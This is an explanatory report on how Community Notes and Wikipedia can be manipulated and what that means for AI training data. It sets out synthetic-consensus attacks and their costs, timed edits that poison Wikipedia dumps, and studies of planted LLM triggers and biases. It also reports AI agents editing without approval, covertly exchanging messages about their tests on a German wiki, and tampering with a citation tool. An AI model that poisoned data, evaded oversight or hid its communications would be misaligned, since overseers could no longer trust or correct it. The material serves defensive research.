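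A few very active volunteers strongly influence which notes appear. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's published code on about 184 million real ratings, leaving out the most active raters. Without the top ten, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3%) would not have appeared, and 7,768 other notes would have lost the label "not helpful". Without the top 10,000 (about 0.8% of all raters, though the paper mistakenly gives 0.007%), only 69% of the notes labelled "not helpful" in either the full or the reduced run got that label in both.

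About a fifth of raters supply four fifths of the ratings. Among people who rate notes on posts by politicians and other partisan accounts, the most active are also the most partisan. This doesn't show that the top ten raters did anything wrong. The test mainly shows how much X depends on them, because the 4,587 notes needed their ratings to appear. If they lost interest, readers would see fewer notes, and anyone who took over their accounts would have far more influence than ten ordinary raters.

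### Faking agreement between opponents

An attacker can hide a note with hostile ratings alone, but getting a bad note displayed requires approval from accounts that the algorithm places on opposite sides. Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford University and X, showed that one operator could supply approval from both sides.

The model classifies raters only by their past ratings, so an account that has rated like a left-wing user counts as one, whoever controls it. In a simulation, the researchers spread 100 accounts across positions from −0.4 to 0.4. If accounts from both ends of that range then endorsed the same note, the model would count their support as agreement between opponents.

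The researchers then took real notes that were less than two weeks old and calculated how many extra ratings it would take to push each one over the threshold. This table shows how many needed fewer than ten:

| Note's starting score | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (range for "not helpful") | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
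| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The second set of figures assumes that an attacker could reach the extreme positions of some real raters, which the simulated accounts did not.

Each row includes the notes in the rows above it, so the risk rises faster with a note's score than the table suggests. At most 1% of notes in the lowest quarter were vulnerable, so about 13% to 20% of those in the next quarter must have been. Notes that raters had already rejected were safe from an attack of this size. An attacker would do better with a plausible but false note that raters had not yet clearly accepted or rejected.

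Selvam and colleagues describe the notes in the lower half as "lower quality", but a note can also score low because of its tone or a lack of raters. Some of the notes that an attacker could push over the threshold would therefore be accurate, and readers might even benefit from seeing them. The system would still be harmed, because readers could no longer take the label as evidence that real opponents had agreed.

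The British and Telegram campaigns both tried to hide notes. We can't learn much from them about how often people fake agreement, because a note that succeeded through faked agreement would look like any other note that both sides liked.

### When a "not helpful" rating raises the score

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes increase a note's score. The model fits a line to a note's ratings, and the note's score depends on the line's height at the centre. A single rating far from the others can tilt the line and raise that height.

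Suppose 40 raters at position −0.5 all call a note helpful, and nobody else has rated it. Then someone further out on the same side, at −1, calls it unhelpful. The line now has to climb from the low rating at −1 to the high ones at −0.5, and if it keeps climbing, it will be higher at the centre than before. With X's current penalties, the note's score would rise from about 0.27 to 0.32. One extremist's dislike has raised the rating the model predicts from moderates, although no moderate has rated the note.

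This flaw alone can't get a one-sided note displayed, because X also requires "helpful" ratings from both sides. Conversely, a "somewhat helpful" rating can lower a note's score. From a typical rater, such a rating is only 0.16 above the model's prediction, so it lowers the score of a note that is close to 0.40, just as any average falls when we add a number below it.

### What the defences cost

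X adds several checks to the core model. One looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike, and X can then drop their ratings or recalculate a note's score without them. This works best against an attacker who uses the same accounts on many notes, because each reuse adds evidence of the pattern. But honest people who share political views and follow the same accounts will also rate alike. If X drops their ratings by mistake, good notes will be less likely to appear.

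Another check requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. It stops notes that only one side supports, but it makes synthetic consensus only slightly harder, since an attacker who has faked both sides will usually meet the requirement anyway. A third check recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters and makes the note wait for more ratings if the result is too low. This limits the influence of heavily used accounts, but it also delays notes that depend on X's most dedicated volunteers.

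The defence that Selvam and colleagues deployed uses ratings that X requests. Most contributors choose which notes to rate, but X also invites some of them to rate particular notes. The new filter calculates a second score from the invited ratings alone and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker who has ten accounts rate a note can't influence this second score unless X happens to invite them.

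To compare defences, the researchers estimated what it would cost to fake agreement on one note:

cost = model + ratings × (accounts per rating × cost of an account + cost of a rating)

The attacker needs a model that predicts how the algorithm will score notes. Building one costs almost nothing because X publishes its code and data. An account costs about $3 a month, mainly for a phone number, and paying someone for the ten seconds it takes to give a rating costs about $0.05. If a note needs ten ratings and every account can rate it, the total is 10 × (1 × $3 + $0.05), or $30.50. If X counted ratings only from a random 1% of accounts, the attacker would need about 100 accounts for each rating that counted, and the total would be 10 × (100 × $3 + $0.05), or about $3,000.

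These figures are useful for comparing defences but are poor estimates of what an attack would cost. X requires accounts to be at least six months old, and keeping ten phone numbers for that long would raise the first figure to about $180. But ten accounts that promoted 20 notes in one month would cost only about $2 per note, until X noticed the pattern. The hundredfold increase also assumes that only the sampled ratings count, whereas X still counts everyone's ratings and uses the sample as a check. Even $3,000 would be a small expense for a government or a large company. Running 1,000 verified accounts without being detected is probably harder than paying for them.

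The filter needs enough invited ratings to work well, and many notes have few. Laprevotte looked at two sets of 11,000 to 12,000 notes each that alternative rules would have added. Only 5.5% of the notes in one set and 29% in the other had at least three usable ratings from people X had shown notes at random. Three ratings can easily mislead, because even if 80% of contributors like a note, at least two of three chosen at random will dislike it about one time in ten. If the filter acts on so few ratings, it will block some good notes by accident, but waiting for more ratings will delay them.

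The alternatives have drawbacks too. Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest contributors, and tests to keep out bots would slow everyone down. A higher threshold would hide more good notes. A second line of disagreement in the model might capture differences in taste, such as whether people like jokes, rather than politics. If X stopped publishing its ratings, which now appear after 48 hours, attackers would find it harder to work out where accounts and notes stand, but outsiders would have far less chance of detecting a campaign. Without these data, Nudo and colleagues could not have found out how much depends on ten people.

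Some changes reduce one kind of failure and increase the other. Laprevotte proposes publishing notes whose support is stronger than that of earlier published notes. One established account could then hide 5.6% of displayed notes, down from 24.4%, but five such accounts could get 17.7% of hidden notes displayed, up from 4.0%. An extra safety margin would lower the 17.7% to 11.9%, but the rule would then add about 20,000 notes instead of 36,000.

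Goyal and colleagues hope that their method, which gives reliable raters more influence, will also weaken simple attacks. But a patient attacker could presumably earn that influence by first rating other notes sensibly.

### Objections to the evidence

Truong and colleagues' percentages come from simulated raters, so they don't show that X's real system would collapse at 12%. These raters also differ along a single dimension, as the algorithm assumes, which makes the test easier in one respect than real life, where people disagree about more than one thing. But Nudo and colleagues also found, using real ratings, that a few raters can decide whether a note appears.

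Selvam and colleagues used real notes but left out X's other safeguards, so their figure of 7.0% to 10.7% is probably too high for X as it now operates. But some of their choices understate the risk. They looked for the best extra rating one at a time, which can miss a smaller combination that works as well, and they gave every fake account average leniency, although praise from an account with a harsh reputation would count for more. The figures may not apply to Meta either, which Selvam and colleagues say also has additional protections that outsiders can't test.

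Their calculation also stops when a note appears. On X, displaying a note brings in new raters, some of whom may vote a bad one back down. The hostile reaction that Chuai and colleagues regard as a threat to good notes would limit the damage here, but many people might read the bad note before it disappeared.

Four of the seven researchers behind the study work on Community Notes at xAI, which runs the programme, and the lead author was an intern there. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about their remedy, a new filter, but it doesn't make the attack less credible, because employees have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own product. The researchers say that X put the filter into use before they published, and X has released the code, but they don't report how many forged notes the filter stops or how many good ones it delays. An independent team could measure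 both by repeating the simulated attack with the filter switched on.

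## Choosing which version of a page to collect

X locks a Community Note's status after two weeks, but a Wikipedia article never becomes final, so a developer who wants to use the article has to choose a version.

### How a snapshot preserves a deleted edit

The Wikimedia Foundation publishes regular snapshots, called dumps, of every Wikipedia so that developers don't have to crawl the live site. Its software copies the current version of each page and doesn't check later whether editors have undone the latest change. Suppose somebody adds a false dose to an article about a medicine at noon, the software copies the page at 12:05, and a volunteer reverts the edit at 12:10. Readers could see the false dose for only ten minutes, but it stays in that snapshot permanently.

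This would rarely happen by chance. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attacker could cause it deliberately, because Wikimedia copied pages in a regular order on published dates. They conservatively estimated that an attacker who edited each page just before it was copied could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in a snapshot.

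The researchers calculated the figure from the 2022 snapshots and the speed of past reverts, allowing the attacker one attempt per page. They thought an attacker could time an edit to within roughly an hour, and about 32% of reverts took longer than that. For other languages, their estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Many smaller editions were more exposed because they take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each page will be copied.

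The 6.5% is more useful as a success rate for malicious edits than as a forecast of how much of Wikipedia would be altered. To alter 6.5% of the encyclopedia, an attacker would have to edit all of its roughly seven million articles in about a day, and the site normally receives fewer than 200,000 edits a day. Carlini and colleagues accept that speed limits and blocks would probably prevent this. An attacker interested in one subject could still edit a few hundred pages and expect about one edit in 15 to reach the snapshot.

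Carlini and colleagues warned Wikimedia, which acknowledged the weakness. They suggested copying the pages in random order over a longer period, or holding the snapshot for a day or so and applying trusted editors' reverts before releasing it.

Wikimedia has since changed the dumps, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it cut them from two a month to one and began publishing a new set of files, which it described as more stable (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The new files draw on a table of current revisions that Wikimedia updates daily (Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*), so the timing the researchers measured in 2022 may not apply to them. But Wikimedia also kept the older file of article text, and the announcement mentions neither a random order nor a holding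 period. A developer can't assume that the weakness has gone, or that the 6.5% figure is still current.

Instead of the dumps, developers can also use Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service. It has supplied changes in hourly files since July 2025, according to its *API Changelog*. A developer who collects pages this way can choose between revisions rather than taking whichever one was current at the time of a monthly snapshot.

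### Planting a trigger

The effect of a few hundred altered pages depends on the attacker's goal. Data poisoning means placing text where developers will collect it for training, to change what a model learns. One goal is to plant a trigger, a phrase that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. Another is to slant the model's answers to everyone who asks about a subject.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest test of triggers. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training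 text and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage, probably because ordinary text never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it doesn't contradict what the model learns from the 250 documents.

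Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and the result may not apply to more harmful ones. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the trigger's effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers still work after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, says attackers are mainly limited by how hard it is to get their text into the training data, not by the number of documents they need.

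At a success rate of 6.5%, getting 250 documents into one Wikipedia snapshot would take about 3,850 timed edits. If each edit added a few hundred words of nonsense, patrollers would probably notice so many edits, even if too late to keep them out of the snapshot. Developers could then discard that snapshot.

### Shifting a belief

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned data survive later training. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models to follow instructions and to prefer helpful, harmless answers, as developers do for chatbots. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect. One used a trigger to make the model produce gibberish, and another used a trigger to make it repeat its private instructions. The third needed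 no trigger and biased the model's comparisons, for example between two makes of printer. The fourth, a trigger meant to switch off safety training, did not survive the later training.

The gibberish trigger also survived when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned, but the researchers didn't test the effect on beliefs at poisoning rates below 0.1%. They trained their models for only about 5% of a full training run.

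Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a model's training data through Wikipedia alone. They multiply the 6.5% by Wikipedia's share of their data, which they give as 4.3%. That share looks like a mistake, because the first release of Dolma, the collection they used, contained about 4.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, or 0.14%. The result should then be about 0.009%, which is about a thirtieth of their figure and well below the level at which they tested beliefs. Wikipedia's weight in Olmo 3's main mix is 0.042%, so even someone who controlled every article couldn't poison 0.1% of that mix.

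Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a different route, the comments that readers leave under web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random page would end up in a model's training data:

- 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages had comments;
- 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text;
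- 5.5% of those then passed the filters that Olmo 3's developers use to remove poor text.

Multiplying these together gives 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of a web crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes to Olmo 3's pool. They conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to place 250 documents. That range is probably too high, because an attacker can skip pages without comments. About 4% of attempts on the remaining pages would succeed, so roughly 6,300 attempts would be enough if every site accepted the comment. Many sites would not accept it, and the researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites.

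They also trained five small models on web text with planted comparisons that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model, at 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained on clean text. Instruction tuning (further training on examples of good answers) reduced this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6 in the largest model, but only from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest, which had 65 million parameters.

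Most of the planted text imitated a chat between a user and an assistant. One version left out the speaker labels, which made it the closest to ordinary prose, and its effect on the largest model disappeared after instruction tuning. This is mildly reassuring about Wikipedia, but the test used only 20 new comparisons for each pair of companies, and the model had 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Zhang and colleagues found that biased comparisons survived in models several times larger. They used different instruction data, which may explain the disagreement, so it is not yet clear whether instruction tuning reliably removes a planted belief.

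Before instruction tuning, the amount of planted text also seems to matter more for a model's beliefs than the text's share of the training data. Two of Graf and colleagues' models were trained on similar amounts of planted text, roughly 260,000 and 280,000 tokens by my estimate from their training lengths, but the second was trained on 11 times as much clean text. Their beliefs shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points.

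Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the planted text, as developers often do now to produce training data. The rewriting removed the gibberish but kept about two thirds of the slanted claims. Someone who wants to shift a belief has to write plausible text anyway, and plausible text may stay on a Wikipedia page for months even if the edit isn't carefully timed.

### What a waiting period removes

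An obvious defence is to collect only text that has stayed unchanged for a while. Suppose that 1% of pages get a bad edit each month, and that 95% of these edits last an hour and the other 5% last 60 days. A million pages would then get 9,500 short-lived edits and 500 long-lived ones a month. At a random moment, about 13 pages would contain a short-lived edit (9,500 × 1/720 of a month) and 1,000 a long-lived one (500 × 2 months). About 0.1% of pages would therefore be bad, nearly all of them because of slow corrections, as in the earlier example of correction times.

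If vandals timed all 9,500 short-lived edits to fall just before the software copied each page, the snapshot would contain 10,500 bad pages instead of 1,013. A waiting period of a few hours would keep those edits out, but if nobody is timing edits, it would remove only 13 bad pages.

A longer wait doesn't necessarily help with the rest. If the developer takes the newest revision that has stood for seven days, an error that editors take 60 days to fix enters the collection on day 7. The corrected version also has to stand for a week, so the error stays in the collection until day 67, which is still 60 days.

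To shorten the error's life, the developer has to let corrections through faster than additions. One way is to take a snapshot, wait, and then drop whatever editors have reverted in the meantime, much as Carlini and colleagues proposed:

| Rule | Bad pages per million |
|---|---|
| Newest revision, no timed edits | 1,013 |
| Newest revision, all short-lived edits timed | 10,500 |
| Newest revision that has stood for 7 days | 1,000 |
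| Snapshot without text reverted in the next 7 days | 883 |
| Snapshot without text reverted in the next 30 days | 500 |
| Snapshot without text reverted in the next 60 days | 0 |

The zero in the last row depends on the assumption that no error lasts more than 60 days. On the real site, xcollazo found that editors made 62% of all reverts within a week of the edit, 70% within 30 days and 77% within 90 days. That count includes routine maintenance, but even so, each extra month of waiting seems to catch fewer errors. No practical wait would have caught the slant in Croatian Wikipedia, which lasted about a decade.

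### Four ways to choose a revision

The newest revision is the freshest and includes every correction that editors have made, but it also includes any vandalism they haven't yet found.

Collecting the newest revision that has stood unchanged for a set period avoids brief vandalism, but this rule works badly on busy pages. If editors change an article once a day on average, at random times, the chance that a given version stands for a week is about 1 in 1,100, so a suitable version would appear roughly once every three years. A developer can avoid this problem by applying the rule to each sentence instead of the whole page.

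Wikimedia once considered making this choice for developers. *Okapi* (RBrounley_WMF, 2020) proposed five versions of each Wikipedia, from a raw feed to a "safest" one. In the four filtered versions, an edit that passed an automatic vandalism score would wait between five minutes and six hours. Edits by people without an account would wait between 30 minutes and a day, unless enough edits had already come from their internet address.

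Wikimedia's own researchers objected. One was confident that six hours was wrong as a single rule for all projects, because the right wait depends on how many people read and watch a page. Another said the scores work well for detecting slurs and spam but can't be used to check whether a vaccine's release date is right. People could also make trivial edits to reach the required number. The researchers wanted Wikimedia to publish the underlying measurements and let each developer set the rules.

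Wikimedia Enterprise now does roughly that. It supplies a revert-risk score, the page's protection level and the editor's experience with each revision. *What are Credibility Signals* states that these signals are not judgements of good and bad edits. An example in Wikimedia Enterprise's documentation shows why a developer shouldn't rely on the score alone. An editor with 1,632 edits tried to simplify one cell of a table in the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, and the model estimated a 72% chance that the edit would be reverted.

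A reviewed revision is one that a trusted user has approved. Someone has therefore checked the edit before it is collected, but reviewers mostly look for obvious vandalism, and many editions don't review ordinary edits at all. Corrections have to wait for review like any other edit. Where a small group has taken control of an edition, its members may also be the reviewers.

The developer can also compare several revisions. Graf and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for web pages, to flag those where new comments appear between crawls. Settling differences by majority vote would be a mistake, because an error that lasts 60 days can appear in two of three monthly copies and so be kept. If editors removed a four-month-old hoax last week, all but the newest copy would still contain it, and the vote would restore it. Requiring a sentence to appear in all three copies would avoid both problems,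 but would exclude everything written in the past two months.

Comparison is more useful for finding changes that a person or another source should check. Some differences will still be false alarms, because Wikimedia's new revision history has duplicate rows and other faults, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues*.

| Version | Cost in freshness | Cost in lost corrections |
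|---|---|---|
| Newest revision | None | None |
| Newest revision unchanged for a set period | At least that period, and possibly years on busy pages | Corrections wait as long as additions |
| Reviewed revision | The length of the review queue | Corrections wait in the same queue |
| Several revisions compared | Up to the time between the oldest and newest copies | A majority vote can restore a corrected error |

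Freshness matters little for training, because developers usually release a model months after collecting its data. The best choice is probably to take a snapshot, wait at least a month and then remove what editors have reverted. This loses some good text, because editors also revert accurate facts. An attacker could also use the wait to delete a true but unwelcome sentence, so Carlini and colleagues would accept only trusted editors' changes during that time. Removals of private information or of damaging claims about living people should take effect immediately, no matter who makes the removal.

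With live retrieval, the developer doesn't have time to see which changes editors will revert, and users often ask about recent events. Vandals also prefer pages in the news, so short-lived edits will mislead more users than their share of bad pages suggests. A reasonable compromise is to give the model the newest text that has stood for a day, along with any later changes marked as recent. The model could then use a recent change only if a second source confirms it. Corrections shouldn't need confirmation, so if an editor has just removed a claim, the model should stop repeating it.

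## AI-written contributions and whether they degrade the crowd's work

Waiting for volunteers to revert bad edits helps only if they can check new text as fast as people add it. Language models can now write fluent paragraphs with footnotes in seconds, but checking a footnote still means opening the source and reading it. A model's mistake can also enter an article and then reach the next model, creating a feedback loop.

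### How much of the text is AI-written

In the best-known study of Wikipedia, from 2024, AI detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles and smaller shares of new German, French and Italian ones, according to The Living Library's *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. The researchers had set the detectors to flag only 1% of articles from before the chatbot era. Allowing for false alarms leaves about 4% of new English articles, plus any AI-written ones the detectors missed. The flagged articles were often self-promotional or one-sided.

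Newer figures for the English edition cover narrower groups. Wiki Education, a non-profit whose programmes supply about 19% of the edition's new active editors, ran an AI-text detector called Pangram on the 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. The organisation's 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, reports that the flagged share of students' work peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10% after staff began to intervene. Newcomers without this supervision probably use AI more.

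Editors also tag articles they believe AI wrote. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, counted 11,882 such tags on English Wikipedia between October 2024 and September 2026. Editors placed about 190 a month until November 2025 and about 920 a month after that. But three people placed 70% of the tags, so the increase may partly reflect how hard those three were looking. The tags cover 11,780 pages, a tiny fraction of the encyclopedia, and presumably nobody has checked most of the untagged pages for AI writing.

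Editors who tag a page as AI-written are also judging its style. Morgenstern and colleagues found that Wikipedia's editors took enthusiastic, promotional prose as a sign of AI, while students in Vermont were suspicious of neutral, unemotional prose. A developer who excluded every tagged page would lose some clumsy human writing and keep AI text that reads like a good encyclopedia.

The rest of the web matters too, because Wikipedia's editors cite it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share had risen by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them and 11.6% on the most central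 sites. The most central sites include Wikimedia's, Yahoo, WordPress and many others, so 11.6% isn't an estimate for Wikipedia.

The Pew Research Center's figure is much lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Both teams used the same open version of Pangram, but Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes and left out very short pages. Pew's figure being for English pages doesn't explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Some of the disagreement may be about whether to count a page whose owner only asked a chatbot to polish it.

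Bestvater and colleagues put the share at over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release. The marketing firm Graphite, which looked only at new English articles, found that about half had been mainly AI-generated since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). These figures are more relevant than the share for the whole web to an editor looking for a source on a recent event. Both are far below a 2022 Europol estimate, quoted in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

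The figures for Reddit are older. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5% of 982,000 posts from January 2022 to July 2024. That average includes almost a year from before ChatGPT existed, so the share must have been higher by the end of that period, and it has probably risen since.

AI contributes most to Community Notes, where X invites it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's own AI writer produced 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those displayed. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as everyone else's. If 10.7% of all notes were displayed, as in Laprevotte's count for a longer period that includes June, the display rate would be about 13.6% for X's writer and 8.7% for all other writers, human and AI. X's writer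 also deletes notes that are doing badly, which may inflate its rate.

### A rule against AI text, and agents that edited anyway

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline stating that AI text often violates the site's core content policies and that "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports two exceptions, which let editors use a model to suggest corrections to their own writing and to help with translation. Other language editions make their own rules, and some communities have built their own AI tools.

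The guideline came just after a dispute about TomWikiAssist, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). According to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, the agent had worked on articles including "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", which cover two approaches to keeping AI systems under control. Editors identified it in early March and blocked it for running as a bot without the approval that Wikipedia's rules already required.

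Its operator, the technology executive Bryan Jacobs, had told the agent to edit Wikipedia but let it choose the articles. Jacobs thought important material was missing and called the ban an overreaction. Some of the edits may well have been good. But because the bot had not been approved, volunteers had to discover it before they could check its work, and by the agent's own account it had been editing for weeks. The agent also published blog posts objecting to the block. Jacobs "might have suggested" these posts, so they are poor evidence of an AI system acting on its own initiative.

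A much larger case involved DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes an investigation by a group of independent researchers, which found that agents made more than 15,000 edits there over about two months in 2026. The agents used the wiki's pages to exchange messages about tests that OpenAI was running on them. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

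The agents weren't trying to mislead DseWiki's readers, and the wiki had few of them. The danger for a developer is that a crawler would have collected the agents' messages as the work of a human community. Before trusting a small wiki because anyone can correct it, a developer should check that people are still correcting it.

On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that it had investigated its own sites and found edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated, but none on pages that general readers see. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandboxes", areas for trying out edits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). A few changed the settings of a citation tool in ways the Foundation called potentially malicious. Agents also tried and failed to compromise a note-taking tool, and the Foundation found no sign that they had breached its systems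 or data.

The agents also made millions of automated requests, which the Foundation said "may have contributed" to a partial outage of a data service in May. OpenAI said it had so far found no evidence of a link, according to RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026). Whether the agents contributed remains unsettled, but the outage has little bearing on the encyclopedia's accuracy. The findings on accuracy are reassuring about these agents and less so about others. The Foundation warned that agents might make misleading edits at scale, which volunteers and its security staff would have to find and undo (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026).

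### Errors that return to their source

In the simplest feedback loop, a model learns or retrieves an error from an article. Someone then asks the model for a draft and pastes it, with the error, into another article, so the next model has two sources for the same error.

About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in 2025 reading the 178 flagged articles. Only 7% of these AI drafts had invented sources. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning that the cited source was real and looked relevant but didn't contain the claim. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

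This is worse for a developer than an invented source, because software can easily detect a dead link. A sentence that fails verification may still be true, so these results don't give an error rate. They also show only how AI errors enter Wikipedia. Nobody in the review traced an error from an article into a model and back. But a reader who trusts a footnote that fails verification is unknowingly relying on the model's memory.

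Translation can spread errors in the same way. Since May 2025, Korean Wikipedia editors have been able to use WikiVault, an AI tool built by a community member, mainly to translate English articles. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten of its users for *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*. One said that using WikiVault "starts from the assumption" that the English article's sources are reasonably sound, partly because some are hard to obtain in Korea. Another had noticed more editors treating English Wikipedia's style as correct, even where Korean editors had agreed on a different one.

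If the English article is wrong, a translation of it will repeat the mistake. Some developers might compare language editions to check a fact, which is sensible when the editors have worked from different sources. WikiVault tags its edits, so developers can identify translated passages and avoid counting them as independent confirmation.

### Claims that outlets confirm after copying them

A false claim on Wikipedia can also end up with a citation to a real article. Somebody invents a fact, a journalist copies it, and an editor then cites the journalist's article as the source. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) notes that such cases were on record by 2009, long before chatbots. They are possible because Wikipedia relies on published sources, and a newspaper article can count as evidence even when it copied the claim from Wikipedia.

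AI makes the copying faster and lets it happen in more places. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* also describes two academic papers that passed peer review and were published with a chatbot's apology still in the text. The publisher later marked them as removed. The apology made those papers easy to spot, but a paper whose author had deleted it might still be available for an editor to cite.

A page's history can show whether a claim was on Wikipedia before its cited source was published. If a sentence was added in March and the news article it cites came out in June, the journalist may have taken the claim from Wikipedia. The journalist could have confirmed it independently, but a developer shouldn't count the article as confirmation without some sign of original reporting.

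Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, adds to the problem because it looks like a separate reference work but draws on Wikipedia. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found that Grokipedia tends to include Wikipedia's most popular pages, and that Grok was more likely to rewrite those with many references, edits and reverts.

On uncontroversial subjects, then, Grokipedia may agree with Wikipedia because it has kept Wikipedia's text, so a chatbot that cites both may have only one source. Grokipedia is more likely to give a version written by an AI model when the subject is disputed. We can't tell from the study which version is more accurate, and Grok may sometimes remove a slant that Wikipedia's editors have defended for years. Developers should still treat Grokipedia as AI output and check its references, rather than class it as a crowd-verified source.

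### More text than reviewers can read

WikiVault offers the best evidence of what happens when editors add text faster than others can review it, because its edits are labelled and most of its users were experienced. Nearly 80% had made more than 1,000 edits before first using it. In the tool's first ten months, 55 people used it to create 7,607 articles, which was 11.1% of Korean Wikipedia's new articles. Their contributions made up 27% of all the text that editors added.

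Song and colleagues compared 4,360 of these articles with others that editors had created in the same week on similar subjects. The WikiVault articles were still 65% longer after twelve weeks, but they attracted no more editing. In the week after they appeared, humans were slightly less likely to edit them than the others. Readers and patrollers therefore had more text to check in each article, but apparently did no more checking.

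Some users published translations immediately and planned to review them later. The category of unreviewed translations grew to 3,366 articles, according to one editor. The community set up a team to work through them, and in February 2026 it limited how many times a day each person could use the tool. One of the people who proposed the limit feared that without it, the backlog would lead to a complete ban on AI.

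The tool did give Korean readers thousands of longer articles, and it let editors take on work that had seemed too daunting. One editor finally translated an article after meaning to for two decades. Editors also kept writing articles on subjects that English Wikipedia doesn't cover, at roughly the same rate as before. The study did not measure how many errors the new articles contain, which is what a developer most needs to know.

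Smaller editions had this problem before language models. Programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and one user generated over a million in Egyptian Arabic, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025). A program that fills in a template from a census can be very accurate, although the quality of the Egyptian Arabic articles is disputed. But the size of these editions is almost no indication of how much their volunteers have checked. A developer who wants more Vietnamese training text could mistake many generated articles for the product of a large community.

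### Readers and volunteers who stop coming

Chatbots could also weaken Wikipedia even if nobody uses them to edit it. If people get their answers from a chatbot, fewer of them visit the site, notice a mistake and become editors. The articles then get worse, and so do the chatbots that rely on them.

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, is the clearest example. Song and colleagues cite several studies that found a sharp drop in questions after ChatGPT's release. Some of the missing questions were probably unnecessary duplicates. But an answer on Stack Overflow is available to everyone, including the developers of future AI models, while a chatbot's answer normally stays in a private conversation.

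Wikipedia has lost readers too. Human page views fell by 8% in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Wikipedia and AI Content*. If they kept falling at that rate for five years, they would drop by about a third. Bots have also made the site more expensive to run. The Foundation reported in 2025 that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024.

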